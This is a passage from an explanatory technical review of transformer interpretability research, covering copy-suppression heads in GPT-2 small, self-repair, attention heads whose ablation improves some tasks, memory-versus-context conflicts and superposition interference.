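The researchers measured damage by the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The partial ablation did 23.1% as much damage as removing the head's whole direct effect, so they attribute the other 76.9% of the effect to copy suppression. The first restriction alone preserved 95.2% of the effect, and the second alone preserved 81.1%.

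The 76.9% figure depends on how the head's effect is measured. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in loss, but summing the absolute changes in loss gives only 45%. McDougall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the many predictions on which the head is not very useful.

Part of the 76.9% isn't specific to a suppressing head. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many of them also kept more than half of their effect, although head 10.7 kept the most. The partial ablation also uses the head's actual attention weights, so it doesn't test whether the account explains where the head attends. When they calculated the attention from the model's current predictions alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. They recovered 61% after allowing for related words and fitting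 two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary.

There is therefore strong evidence that head 10.7 suppresses the words it attends to, but weaker evidence about what makes it attend to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when the head suppresses a word or by how much. Many of the remaining failures involve capitalised words, which the head attends to more than their account predicts.

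### Why lowering a right answer can reduce the loss

Suppose a language model often meets situations in which an earlier word seems likely to come next, and that this word is right 70% of the time. In the other 30%, a single alternative is right, and it gets all the remaining probability. If the model gives the copied word a probability of *p*, its average loss (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms) is

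average loss = −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The expected loss is lowest at *p* = 0.70, where the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose earlier heads raise the probability to 0.95 and a suppressing head brings it back down to 0.70.

| Case | Loss without the suppressing head (*p* = 0.95) | Loss with it (*p* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied word is right | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Copied word is wrong | 3.00 | 1.20 |
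| Average over all cases | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The suppressing head makes the prediction worse in seven cases out of ten, but it lowers the average loss by 0.32 nats because it greatly reduces the loss from the rare mistakes.

Now suppose a researcher tests the model only on questions where the copied word is right. Removing the head cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.05 and raises the logit difference between the copied word and the alternative by 2.1. The head's contribution is negative by both measures, but its contribution to accuracy is zero because the copied word ranks first with or without it. The IOI task is such a test because the right answer is always a name that has already appeared.

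The benefit depends on how often the copied word is right. With the same two probabilities, the head helps if the word is right less than about 85% of the time and hurts if it is right more often. A head that suppressed every copied word by the same amount would therefore help on some kinds of text and hurt on others.

McDougall and colleagues' measurements on real text agree with the direction of this calculation. Removing head 10.7 increases the model's average loss, mostly through its direct effect on the logits. The size of the increase is less clear. It is roughly 0.01 nats in their main plot, on top of a loss of about 3.03, but an appendix note gives a direct effect above 0.05. Both figures are small, as expected for an average over all text, since most predictions involve no doubtful copy for the head to suppress.

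They also found that the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. Hedging would produce this pattern, but other heads show it too. Almost all heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on most predictions even though they help on average.

A more specific test is calibration. A model is well calibrated if the words to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues scored overconfidence on a scale from 0 for perfect calibration to 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads in GPT-2 small increase overconfidence. Head 10.7 stood out for decreasing it, with 11.10 and 8.10 also noticeable. (One sentence in their appendix has the model becoming underconfident without head 10.7. This contradicts their other results and is probably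 a slip, because removing a head that restrains confidence should make the model more confident.)

These results show that the head reduces overconfidence in the trained model, but not that it developed for this reason. McDougall and colleagues warn that the improvement in calibration may be incidental.

### Suppression as a source of self-repair

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that follows the removal of the name mover heads, because the negative heads then have less to suppress. If a negative head lowers the logit difference by 2 before the ablation and by 0.5 afterwards, this change offsets 1.5 of the drop caused by removing the name movers, even though the head still reduces the model's preference for the right answer.

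McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's direct effect on the logit difference before and after ablating the three name mover heads. They then divided the change in each component by the sum of the changes in all of them:

share of self-repair = (effect after − effect before) / sum of this difference over all later components

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. To check that the name mover heads control this behaviour, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the negative heads' input from the name mover heads with input from sentences about three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with a gap of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

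Backup name mover heads compensate differently. They attend less to "Mary" when the name mover heads predict her name, and more after the ablation. Since they copy what they attend to, this extra attention raises the logit of "Mary". Removing the name mover heads therefore strengthens some heads that increase the logit difference and weakens two that reduce it, and both changes limit how far the logit difference falls.

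The signal from the name mover heads contains more than a prediction of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues split it into the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and the remainder, and found that the remainder had a slightly larger influence on where head 10.7 attends. They don't know what information the remainder carries.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, head 11.10, one layer later, suppresses that word less. Ablating only 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more, which hides part of 10.7's effect. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this route through 11.10 accounts for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss.

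### Suppressing heads on other tasks

If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, it should do so even in text without names or grammar. A common test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. Induction heads help the model predict the second half by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Other researchers had already found heads that instead lower that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

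They scored heads in several models on both anti-induction and copy suppression in IOI sentences. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both. A researcher who studied only one of the tasks might conclude that the head has a special role in it, when it is doing the same thing in both. Copying is always right in a repeated sequence, so a suppressing head will look harmful on repeated sequences too.

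*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" in a second sense, for heads that attend from a repeated token to its own earlier occurrence. This sense describes where a head attends, not whether it suppresses anything.

A suppressing head can also help on the IOI task, where such heads had looked harmful. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model. They found one active "negative mover head", 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to. It attends to the second "John", so it lowers the wrong answer. Path patching showed that it had the largest positive effect on the logit difference of any head. Heads 10.7 and 19.1 both suppress the words they attend to, but their contributions have opposite signs because they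 attend to different names.

Merullo and colleagues also tested head 19.1 on questions about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 did little, leaving most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. When the researchers forced it to split its attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Accuracy rose further, to 93.7%, when they did the same to three inhibition heads, which steer the attention of other heads. This caused no new mistakes.

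The increase in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Merullo and colleagues used the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The experiment does show that, on an unrelated task, the head still suppresses what it attends to, and that its contribution depends on where other parts of the model direct its attention.

### How common suppression is

McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on other models to look for copy suppression. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out in the test were among the three with the most negative direct effects on the IOI task, so the larger model contains harmful suppressors as well as the helpful head 19.1. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models trained without dropout.

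A suppressing head does not always respond to an earlier prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies and another suppresses. The two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the result, which could still improve calibration but can't be a response to a mistake in that output.

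Few studies have directly tested copy suppression in large models, and the detailed evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines how language models list several correct answers to a factual question, which requires them to recall new answers without repeating old ones. Most heads both promoted and suppressed tokens to a moderate degree, which gives some reason to doubt that a few specialised heads always do the suppressing. If suppression is spread across many heads, ablating one head at a time may reveal very little of it.

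Neurons can suppress predictions too. McDougall and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found such neurons, one by Bills and colleagues and one by Voita and colleagues. Unlike head 10.7, a neuron can't attend to an earlier "love" in the text, so it can only act on information that attention heads have already moved to its position. Rushing and Nanda, for example, found neurons that erase part of a head's output.

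A neuron could also reduce the model's confidence without suppressing any particular word. It would do this by increasing the norm of the residual stream, so that the final normalisation shrinks every logit difference. This would protect the model against confident mistakes of all kinds.

### Why training produces suppressing heads

Hedging explains how lowering the score of a right answer can reduce the loss, but not why a separate head should do it when the heads that copy words could add less themselves. The reason may be that several heads copy the same word without access to each other's outputs, so the total might be too large even if each adds a sensible amount. A later head can detect the total and reduce it only where it is too high. The layout of GPT-2 small partly fits this explanation, because two of the three name mover heads are in layer 9, before both negative heads. No experiment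 has tested the idea directly.

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible explanations, all of which they describe as speculative:

- Suppressing heads prevent overconfidence. Once the model is nearly certain of a word, more certainty gains almost nothing if the word is right and costs a lot if it is wrong.
- Suppressing heads correct crude copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads then learn the exceptions.
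- Suppressing heads cancel a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output. With a shared matrix, the token the model has just read tends to raise its own logit, as if it were about to come again.

The third explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still shows it. Sharing the matrix might still help explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 models, which do so. Head 10.7 mostly doesn't suppress function words, which could fit any of the three explanations. Seeing "the" once hardly makes another "the" more likely, so there is little crude copying to correct. But function words also tend to have weaker output codes in GPT-2 small, which would fit the other two explanations.

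Chhabra and colleagues provide evidence against the first explanation, that negative name mover heads hedge against copying mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences, where copying the right name is never a mistake. If the heads exist to hedge, this training should weaken them. Instead, the heads suppressed the right name more strongly than before, and this persisted through 100 passes over the data.

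There are two ways to reconcile this with hedging. First, the name mover heads also became stronger, and a head that responds to predictions will suppress more when the predictions are stronger. Second, weakening the negative heads may have had little benefit during training. After three passes, the mean logit difference was 11.56, or odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the right name, so removing the negative heads could hardly have reduced the loss further.

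In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong name, so that it continues "John gave a drink to" with "John". The name mover heads began to promote "John", and the negative name mover heads switched from lowering "Mary" to lowering "John". The researchers found this switch surprising, since the negative heads were already lowering "Mary". Copy suppression predicts the switch, because the heads lower whichever name the model is about to copy.

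Under the second explanation, suppression corrects crude copying, so it should appear together with copying or soon after it. McDougall and colleagues suggested checking this in models saved at intervals during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since examined the order in which the two appear in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

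Early in training, all three models do worse than chance at choosing between the two names. The 160-million-parameter model reaches its lowest point at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it ranks the right name above the wrong one in only 31.7% of sentences, although its loss on ordinary text falls throughout this period. Nine more training runs of a model this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed the same dip.

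Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, replacing each head's output with its average on sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. At this stage the copying heads are the ones with a negative contribution. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the first "John" to another name only in the information these heads read, the heads' support shifted to the new name, so they do copy what they attend to.

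The suppressing head develops later. In the smallest model, Dahiya and Blondin followed head 8.9, which suppresses the repeated name at the end of training. The head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, when the model was recovering. Replacing this head's weights alone in the step-2,000 model with their fully trained values raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. Across the three models, the same replacement closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the lowest point and the end of training.

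One would expect this order if suppression develops to correct crude copying, but the support is indirect. Dahiya and Blondin selected the suppressing heads because removing them from the fully trained models did the most harm on the IOI task, so the selected heads necessarily made positive contributions. This method could not have selected a head like 10.7, which lowers the correct name's logit. They also didn't test whether the heads they followed respond to predictions, as copy suppression requires, or use some other signal that a name has occurred twice.

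It is also unclear why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has begun to copy, or that the order may depend on the training data. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change the data, or how copying develops during training, and see whether the suppressing heads still appear.

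## Components that serve one task and harm another

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small improves predictions on ordinary text but has a negative contribution on the IOI task. Copy suppression is only one way for this to happen. Many tasks share the same components, and a component's output may be useful on some inputs and harmful on others. Task conflict occurs when the model doesn't switch the component off where it does harm, which gives the component a negative contribution to any task that consists mainly of such inputs.

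Two tasks that share an attention head conflict only if the head stays active on inputs where its output does harm. A head can in effect turn off by attending to a token that carries little information, as head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium mostly did on the questions about coloured objects.

A component can harm one task without helping another. For example, training might leave a head with useless noise in its output, and removing that head would improve one task without making any other worse. If the head also helps with another task, removing it will make the model worse at that task. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by looking for inputs on which the model does worse without the head.

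Removing almost any head does a little damage somewhere, so researchers should compare it with the damage from removing other heads at random. Clear damage shows that the head was useful, but finding none may only mean that nobody tested the right task. The average loss on ordinary text covers many tasks at once, but it will barely change if the removed head is useful only on rare inputs.

### Searching for heads that hurt a task

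The 13-point gain in SmolLM3's arithmetic comes from a wider search that Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026. In earlier studies, researchers removed heads where they already suspected a specific problem, such as a clash between two languages. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether they could find harmful heads without suspecting a problem first.

They tested three models of about three billion parameters each: SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which have 576 attention heads, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672. The four tasks were arithmetic, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), choosing the best continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and writing short programs (MBPP). For each model and task, they followed the same steps:

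1. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured accuracy on a discovery set of 2,000 problems, or 374 for MBPP.
2. They kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results.
3. They tested all 165 sets of two or three heads from these ten, then chose the best set of one, two or three. If two sets gave the same gain, they preferred the one that turned fewer right answers into wrong ones.
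4. They measured the effect of the chosen set on separate problems, between 500 and 10,042 of them depending on the task.

The table gives accuracy on the separate problems before and after the removal, in per cent, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.40 → 83.50 (+13.10) | 89.50 → 90.90 (+1.40) | 68.00 → 74.30 (+6.30) |
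| BoolQ | 82.57 → 84.92 (+2.35) | 80.21 → 82.35 (+2.14) | 78.72 → 81.25 (+2.54) |
| HellaSwag | 75.75 → 77.05 (+1.29) | 75.02 → 76.66 (+1.63) | 71.64 → 73.78 (+2.14) |
| MBPP | 50.40 → 52.00 (+1.60) | 60.40 → 62.20 (+1.80) | 47.80 → 53.00 (+5.20) |

All twelve results are gains, but nine are below 3 points, so the 13-point gain is not typical. SmolLM3's gain on MBPP amounts to eight more correct programs out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues ran SmolLM3 in its non-thinking mode, in which it doesn't reason at length before answering. The arithmetic gain might be smaller with reasoning switched on.

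However, the search may have missed larger gains. If two heads cause the same harm, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may look harmless alone and be left out of the top ten. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they don't know how much the chosen heads would change with a different discovery set.

The search doesn't show what the removed heads do. Some may serve another task, but there are simpler possibilities. On BoolQ, for example, a head might push every answer towards "yes". If the model already answers "yes" too often, setting that head to zero would raise accuracy, whether or not the head is useful for anything else. A first test for conflict would be to remove the heads selected for one task and measure the model on the other three, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report doing this.

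They also mention a 2025 paper by another group, Hieu Trung Nguyen and two co-authors, which found that pruning certain heads can improve mathematical reasoning. Nguyen's group also used several pruned versions of a model to produce varied answers to a problem, then selected the best answer. Choosing among answers this way doesn't require heads with a negative contribution, because a pruned version that is worse on average can still solve a problem that the others get wrong.

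### How training can produce a harmful head

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to explain how successful training could leave a harmful head in place, so they analysed a model small enough for exact proofs. The model takes three numbers as input and learns two tasks at once. In both tasks, *U*, *V* and *W* are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *b* and *c* are fixed positive numbers.

| Task | Input | Right answer |
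|---|---|---|
| A | (*U*, *V*, 0) | *bV* |
| B | (*U*, 0, *W*) | 2*U* + *cW* |

The model multiplies the three inputs by coefficients *w*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. The average squared errors are then

error on A = *w*₀² + (*w*₁ − *b*)²

error on B = (*w*₀ − 2)² + (*w*₂ − *c*)²

Training minimises a quarter of the sum of the two errors. It can set *w*₁ and *w*₂ to their exact values, *b* and *c*, because each matters to only one task. But both tasks share *w*₀. Task A requires it to be 0, since *U* does not affect the answer, and task B requires it to be 2. The best compromise is 1, which leaves an error of 1 on each task and a joint loss of 0.5.

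Three attention heads supply the coefficients between them. If a single head supplies all of *w*₀ and nothing else, removing it has these effects:

| | Intact model | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₀ | 1 | 0 |
| Error on A | 1 | 0 |
| Error on B | 1 | 4 |
| Joint loss | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the task score is the negative of the error, the head contributes −1 on task A and +3 on task B. Doubling the head's output would lower the error on B to 0 and raise the error on A to 4. The head is too strong for task A and too weak for task B, even though the training loss is as low as this kind of model can make it. Overfitting can't explain the harm, because the data in the theorem are noiseless and effectively unlimited.

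The benefit depends on how the coefficients are spread over the heads. The loss does not determine this spread, because it depends only on each coefficient's total. Suppose *b* is 3 and each head supplies a third of every coefficient. Removing one head would reduce *w*₀ to 2/3 but also reduce *w*₁ to 2, and the error on A would rise from 1 to 1.44.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids this even split if all the weights start out small and random. Each head's share of a coefficient is roughly the product of four weights, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. If one head's weights are all 0.2 and another's are all 0.1, the first head's weights grow eight times as fast. The head whose weights grow fastest early on therefore supplies almost the whole coefficient. Hardly any error is then left to correct, so the weights of the other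 two heads stay close to their small starting values.

Each coefficient is equally likely to come from any of the heads, independently of the other coefficients. The head that supplies *w*₀ has a 2/3 chance of not supplying *w*₁ and the same chance of not supplying *w*₂. The chance that it supplies neither is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, the probability in the theorem.

This figure is for the cleanest case, but removing the head can help task A in other cases. If the head also supplies *w*₂, removing it still reduces the error on A to 0, because task A doesn't use *W*, but the error on B rises to 4 + *c*². Task A loses something it needs only if the head also supplies *w*₁, and its error then becomes *b*², or 9 if *b* is 3. The chance that removing the head reduces task A's error to nearly 0 is therefore 2/3.

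This last step is easy to check by hand, but the proof that each coefficient ends up in one head is several pages long. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help construct and prove the theorems, and report that they verified the results themselves.

The model omits two things that matter in real networks. First, its three features are given as fixed, separate directions, whereas a language model learns its features and may not keep them so separate. Second, its weight matrices are diagonal, so one feature can never affect how a head uses another.

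The second omission matters more for task conflict. The task can always be identified from the input, because the third number is 0 in task A and never 0 in task B. A model that could combine features would count *U* only when the third number isn't 0, and would make no errors on either task. Diagonal weights rule this out, so the theorem assumes that the model can't switch the shared feature off, but real transformers often can. Nguyen and colleagues therefore present their theorem as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in the three language models.

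Explaining a conflict in a real model therefore also requires explaining why training didn't produce a switch. One possible reason is that the input doesn't contain enough information to determine which behaviour is right.

### Memory against context

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. A language model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the prompt. "Paris" is right here, but if the prompt contained news from after the model's training, the answer in the prompt would be better. The prompt often doesn't indicate which case applies.

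In an early study of this problem, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads responsible in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They took questions about capital cities that the model answered correctly without help, and put a false sentence before each one. In the middle and later layers, they found memory heads, which favour the answer the model has learned, and context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt.

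Jin and colleagues chose which heads to remove by using path patching to measure each head's effect on the balance between the two answers. They took the replacement outputs from a prompt with an unknown-word marker in place of the false capital. They then zeroed the heads that most favoured the unwanted answer.

In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 59.2% to 97.9%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the context from 40.8% to 68.9%. Averaged over eight models, the same removals raised these shares from 49.7% to 93.7% and from 50.3% to 88.8%, respectively. A context head therefore has a negative contribution if the answer from memory ("Paris") counts as right, and a positive one if the answer from the context ("Rome") does.

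Removing the context heads clearly did harm, since the share of answers that GPT-2 XL took from the context fell from 40.8% to 0.6%. Part of this drop is automatic, because every answer that switches to memory is one fewer from the context. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions and say they did not explore how pruning affects the model's original abilities.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ran part of the missing test by applying the same pruning method to newer models and six sets of facts, including capitals, book authors and company founders. They asked each question in three forms: with no false context, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. In every case, the model was meant to give the true answer. The table shows average accuracy (%) before and after pruning.

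| Model | No false context | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 78.1 → 61.2 | 11.3 → 41.1 | 0.2 → 42.4 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 82.5 → 80.6 | 25.9 → 82.0 | 0.2 → 54.5 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 78.7 → 80.7 | 11.0 → 78.1 | 0.4 → 39.2 |

Pruning made all three models much better at resisting false context. But Gemma also lost 17 points on plain questions, and its accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. At least some of its pruned heads were therefore useful for recalling facts, or for something that recall depends on. Llama 2 lost only 2 points and Llama 3 gained 2, so the effect on plain questions depends heavily on the model.

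Some of Gemma's loss may come from general damage rather than a specific conflict. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with the loss from removing the same number of random heads, so we can't tell how much comes from each. A better test would also use questions whose answers appear only in the prompt, where a context head is more likely to be useful than on plain questions.

Li and colleagues also found that a head's effect can reverse when the false context is a paragraph instead of a sentence. In Gemma, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer after one false sentence, by 0.11 to 0.18. After a false paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 and 0.13. So the labels "memory head" and "context head" may hold only for the type of prompt used to test the head.

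In the same study, Li and colleagues removed whole attention or MLP layers from Gemma. Nearly every removal made the true answer less likely on plain questions and more likely after a false paragraph. It is more likely that following a detailed text requires many parts of the model to work together, so that damage almost anywhere weakens the text's influence, than that nearly every layer specialises in following false paragraphs. A negative contribution on misleading prompts may therefore be weak evidence of what the component itself does.

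Removing more heads didn't always help more. After a false paragraph, the intact model gave the target answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when removed alone.

Li and colleagues' analysis of a simplified transformer, with two layers and one head in each, suggests how this can happen. The first head helps the second copy from the context, and the second can also recall facts. If copying is stronger than recall, removing either head weakens copying, so both look like context heads. But once the first head is removed, the second recalls the fact correctly, so removing the second as well loses the correct answer.

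In this model, a single head holds both of the conflicting abilities, so ablation cannot remove one without the other. Nguyen and colleagues' model places each feature in a single head, which often makes it possible to remove one feature without harming the others. The difference comes partly from the architecture, because two abilities in a layer with only one head must share it. Large language models have many heads per layer, but the reversals in Gemma suggest that at least some of those heads still serve more than one function.

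Li and colleagues used these findings to design a method that changes heads without removing them. It uses only four examples to select heads whose adjustment doesn't reduce the probability of the wanted answer on any prompt type. It then runs the model twice. The first run stores the outputs of those heads, and the second adds copies of them multiplied by scaling factors, which can be negative. Because the copies come from an unmodified run, a change to one head doesn't alter the correction for the next.

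With this method, Gemma scored 79.1% on plain questions, 75.3% after one false sentence and 73.4% after a false paragraph. The loss on plain questions that came with pruning is therefore avoidable. However, a model that reliably ignores false documents may also ignore true ones. Checking this would require applying the same intervention to questions where the document is right.

### One language against another

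In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) found attention heads that seem to help with one language and harm others, even though a model could in principle learn to identify the language from the words and switch heads on or off accordingly. Multilingual models tend to get worse at each language as the number of languages grows, and the usual explanation was limited capacity. Held and Yang proposed that some heads specialise in the patterns of one language and add noise when the text is in another.

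They tested this in XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 attention heads. They fine-tuned it, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it on the same sentence pairs in 15 languages, so that differences in content couldn't explain differences in its results between languages.

For each language, Held and Yang estimated every head's Shapley value from accuracy on 512 examples. They sampled only networks that kept at least about half their heads, which avoids the most badly damaged ones. They then removed the four to nine heads per language whose values they were confident were negative.

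Removing the selected heads raised accuracy in every language, by 1.59 points on average. The largest gain was in Chinese, from 73.5% to 77.2%, and the smallest was in Swahili, from 63.4% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered accuracy, for example from 84.1% to 81.5% in English, so the gains depended on which heads were removed.

A second task, labelling words by part of speech, gave more mixed results. In 7 of 13 languages, the method found no harmful heads. In Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, the most striking gain in the study. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3% on average, so about 5 of the 12 points don't depend on choosing particularly harmful heads.

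The fifth head in layer six is the best candidate for a conflict. On the sentence-pair task, its Shapley value was positive for Swahili and strongly negative for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, the head linked the endings of "Huishi" and "Ninaishi", two forms of the verb "live". Held and Yang suggest that the head captures an infrequent pattern in Swahili and more often adds noise in other languages.

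One example is thin evidence for this, and their broader measurement is hard to interpret. They counted the inputs in which every word attended mainly to the separator tokens between sentences, a common sign that a head has nothing to act on. This happened in 56% of Swahili inputs and 41% of inputs in other languages. The head seems to be idle more often in Swahili, which is consistent with it responding to an infrequent pattern but doesn't show that it does anything useful when active.

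English-only fine-tuning might explain why some heads harm Chinese, since that training wouldn't penalise them for it, but it can't explain why a head that harms Chinese also harms English. Removing four heads raised English accuracy by a full point, even though the model had been fine-tuned on English examples of exactly this task.

Held and Yang's results also include a test of whether the removal lowers accuracy in other languages. They took the heads with negative values for English, which include the fifth head in layer six, and removed them for every language. If that head is useful for Swahili, Swahili accuracy should fall. It went from 63.4% to 63.3%, a difference of about five sentence pairs out of 5,000, while removing random heads in the same comparison lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

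The positive Shapley value therefore didn't lead to a noticeable loss. Gains from removing the other heads could have hidden a loss, and removing the fifth head alone would test this. The experiment shows that several heads harm most languages, but not that they help Swahili much. Swahili also has the least training data of any language in XLM-R, so its different Shapley values may be due more to poor training than to the language itself.

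### Keeping a word against replacing it

A conflict is easiest to establish when we can observe the same output helping one task and hurting another. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studies two tasks that allow this. In the first, GPT-2 small reads "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and should continue with "bad". In the second, the prompt ends in "is not", and the model should continue with "good".

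Both tasks are scored by the logit difference, and the right word in one is the wrong word in the other. A head that writes the same thing in both will therefore have direct effects of opposite sign. Only a head that responds to the word "not" can help with both.

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert measured the direct effect of every head on sets of 200 word pairs, using prompts with different amounts of context and instruction. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 lowered the logit difference most when the right answer was the opposite word. In the example above, head 10.1 puts 54% of its attention on "good" at the end of the prompt and raises the logit of "good", which helps after "is not" but hurts after "is". Most of the important heads had opposite effects in the two tasks, so their behavior changed little when "not" appeared.

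This is more specific evidence of conflict than a loss of accuracy on some other task, because the harm and the benefit come from the same behaviour. But it concerns direct effects, and the study didn't remove the heads. The researchers multiplied what head 10.1 reads from the word "good" by a negative number, which makes the head push away from "good". This raised both the logit difference and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the opposite word. Multiplying by zero would have been closer to an ablation. A negative multiplier also adds a push in the right direction, so its effect doesn't measure the head's contribution.

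They also amplified a helpful head, 7.5, which carries the label "Negative" to the end of the prompt. On sentences from film reviews, this raised the share of rewritten sentences with the opposite sentiment from below 50% to above 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%. In the simpler prompts, reversing head 10.1 as well gave no further improvement. The researchers warn that such interventions may have side effects. The "is not" prompts are an obvious place to check for them, because the normal output of head 10.1 is useful there.

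Head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head from the IOI task, is also active here. It attends to "good" and raises the logit difference in favour of the opposite word, most strongly on prompts the model gets wrong. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert conclude that it passes on information about the original word, which the model needs in order to find its opposite.

Copy suppression would be a simpler explanation. Earlier layers predict a second "good", and head 10.7 lowers that prediction. Because the head responds to predictions, it should suppress most on the prompts the model gets wrong, where the prediction of "good" is too strong. If this is correct, the same behaviour that hurts the IOI task helps GPT-2 small replace a word with its opposite, and becomes harmful again after "not", when the copied word is right. One could test this by repeating McDougall and colleagues' partial ablation on these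 prompts, keeping only the head's copy suppression and checking whether its effect on the answer remains.

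## Interference from superposition

A component can also lower a task score through an effect that doesn't help on any input. This can happen when a network represents so many features that their directions in the residual stream overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and the network records it by writing along a particular direction. If two directions overlap, writing one feature causes interference, an unwanted change in what later components read as the other feature.

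### Why a network stores more features than it has dimensions

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Many more can be nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

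recovered features = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x* + *b*)

Here *x* lists how strongly each feature is active, *W* assigns each feature a direction, and *b* is a list of constants. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entry of *W*ᵀ*W* in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of the directions of features *i* and *j*, which determines how much feature *j* changes the reading of feature *i*.

The researchers gave one such network five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, spread around a circle.

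Rarity matters because a feature can interfere with the readings of other features only when it is active. If at most one feature is active, the only possible errors are false readings of inactive features, and the ReLU removes these whenever their overlap with the active feature is negative. Without the ReLU, such false readings would count as errors on almost every input, and Elhage and colleagues note that storing extra features would then never be worthwhile.

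### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network represents three equally important features in two dimensions. If the features are rare, the best arrangement is three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

| Active features (strength 1) | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU | Total squared error |
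|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When features 1 and 2 are both active, feature 1 reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Removing feature 2 restores the reading to 1.

Whether training accepts this error depends on how often it occurs. If each feature is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error of the triangle is

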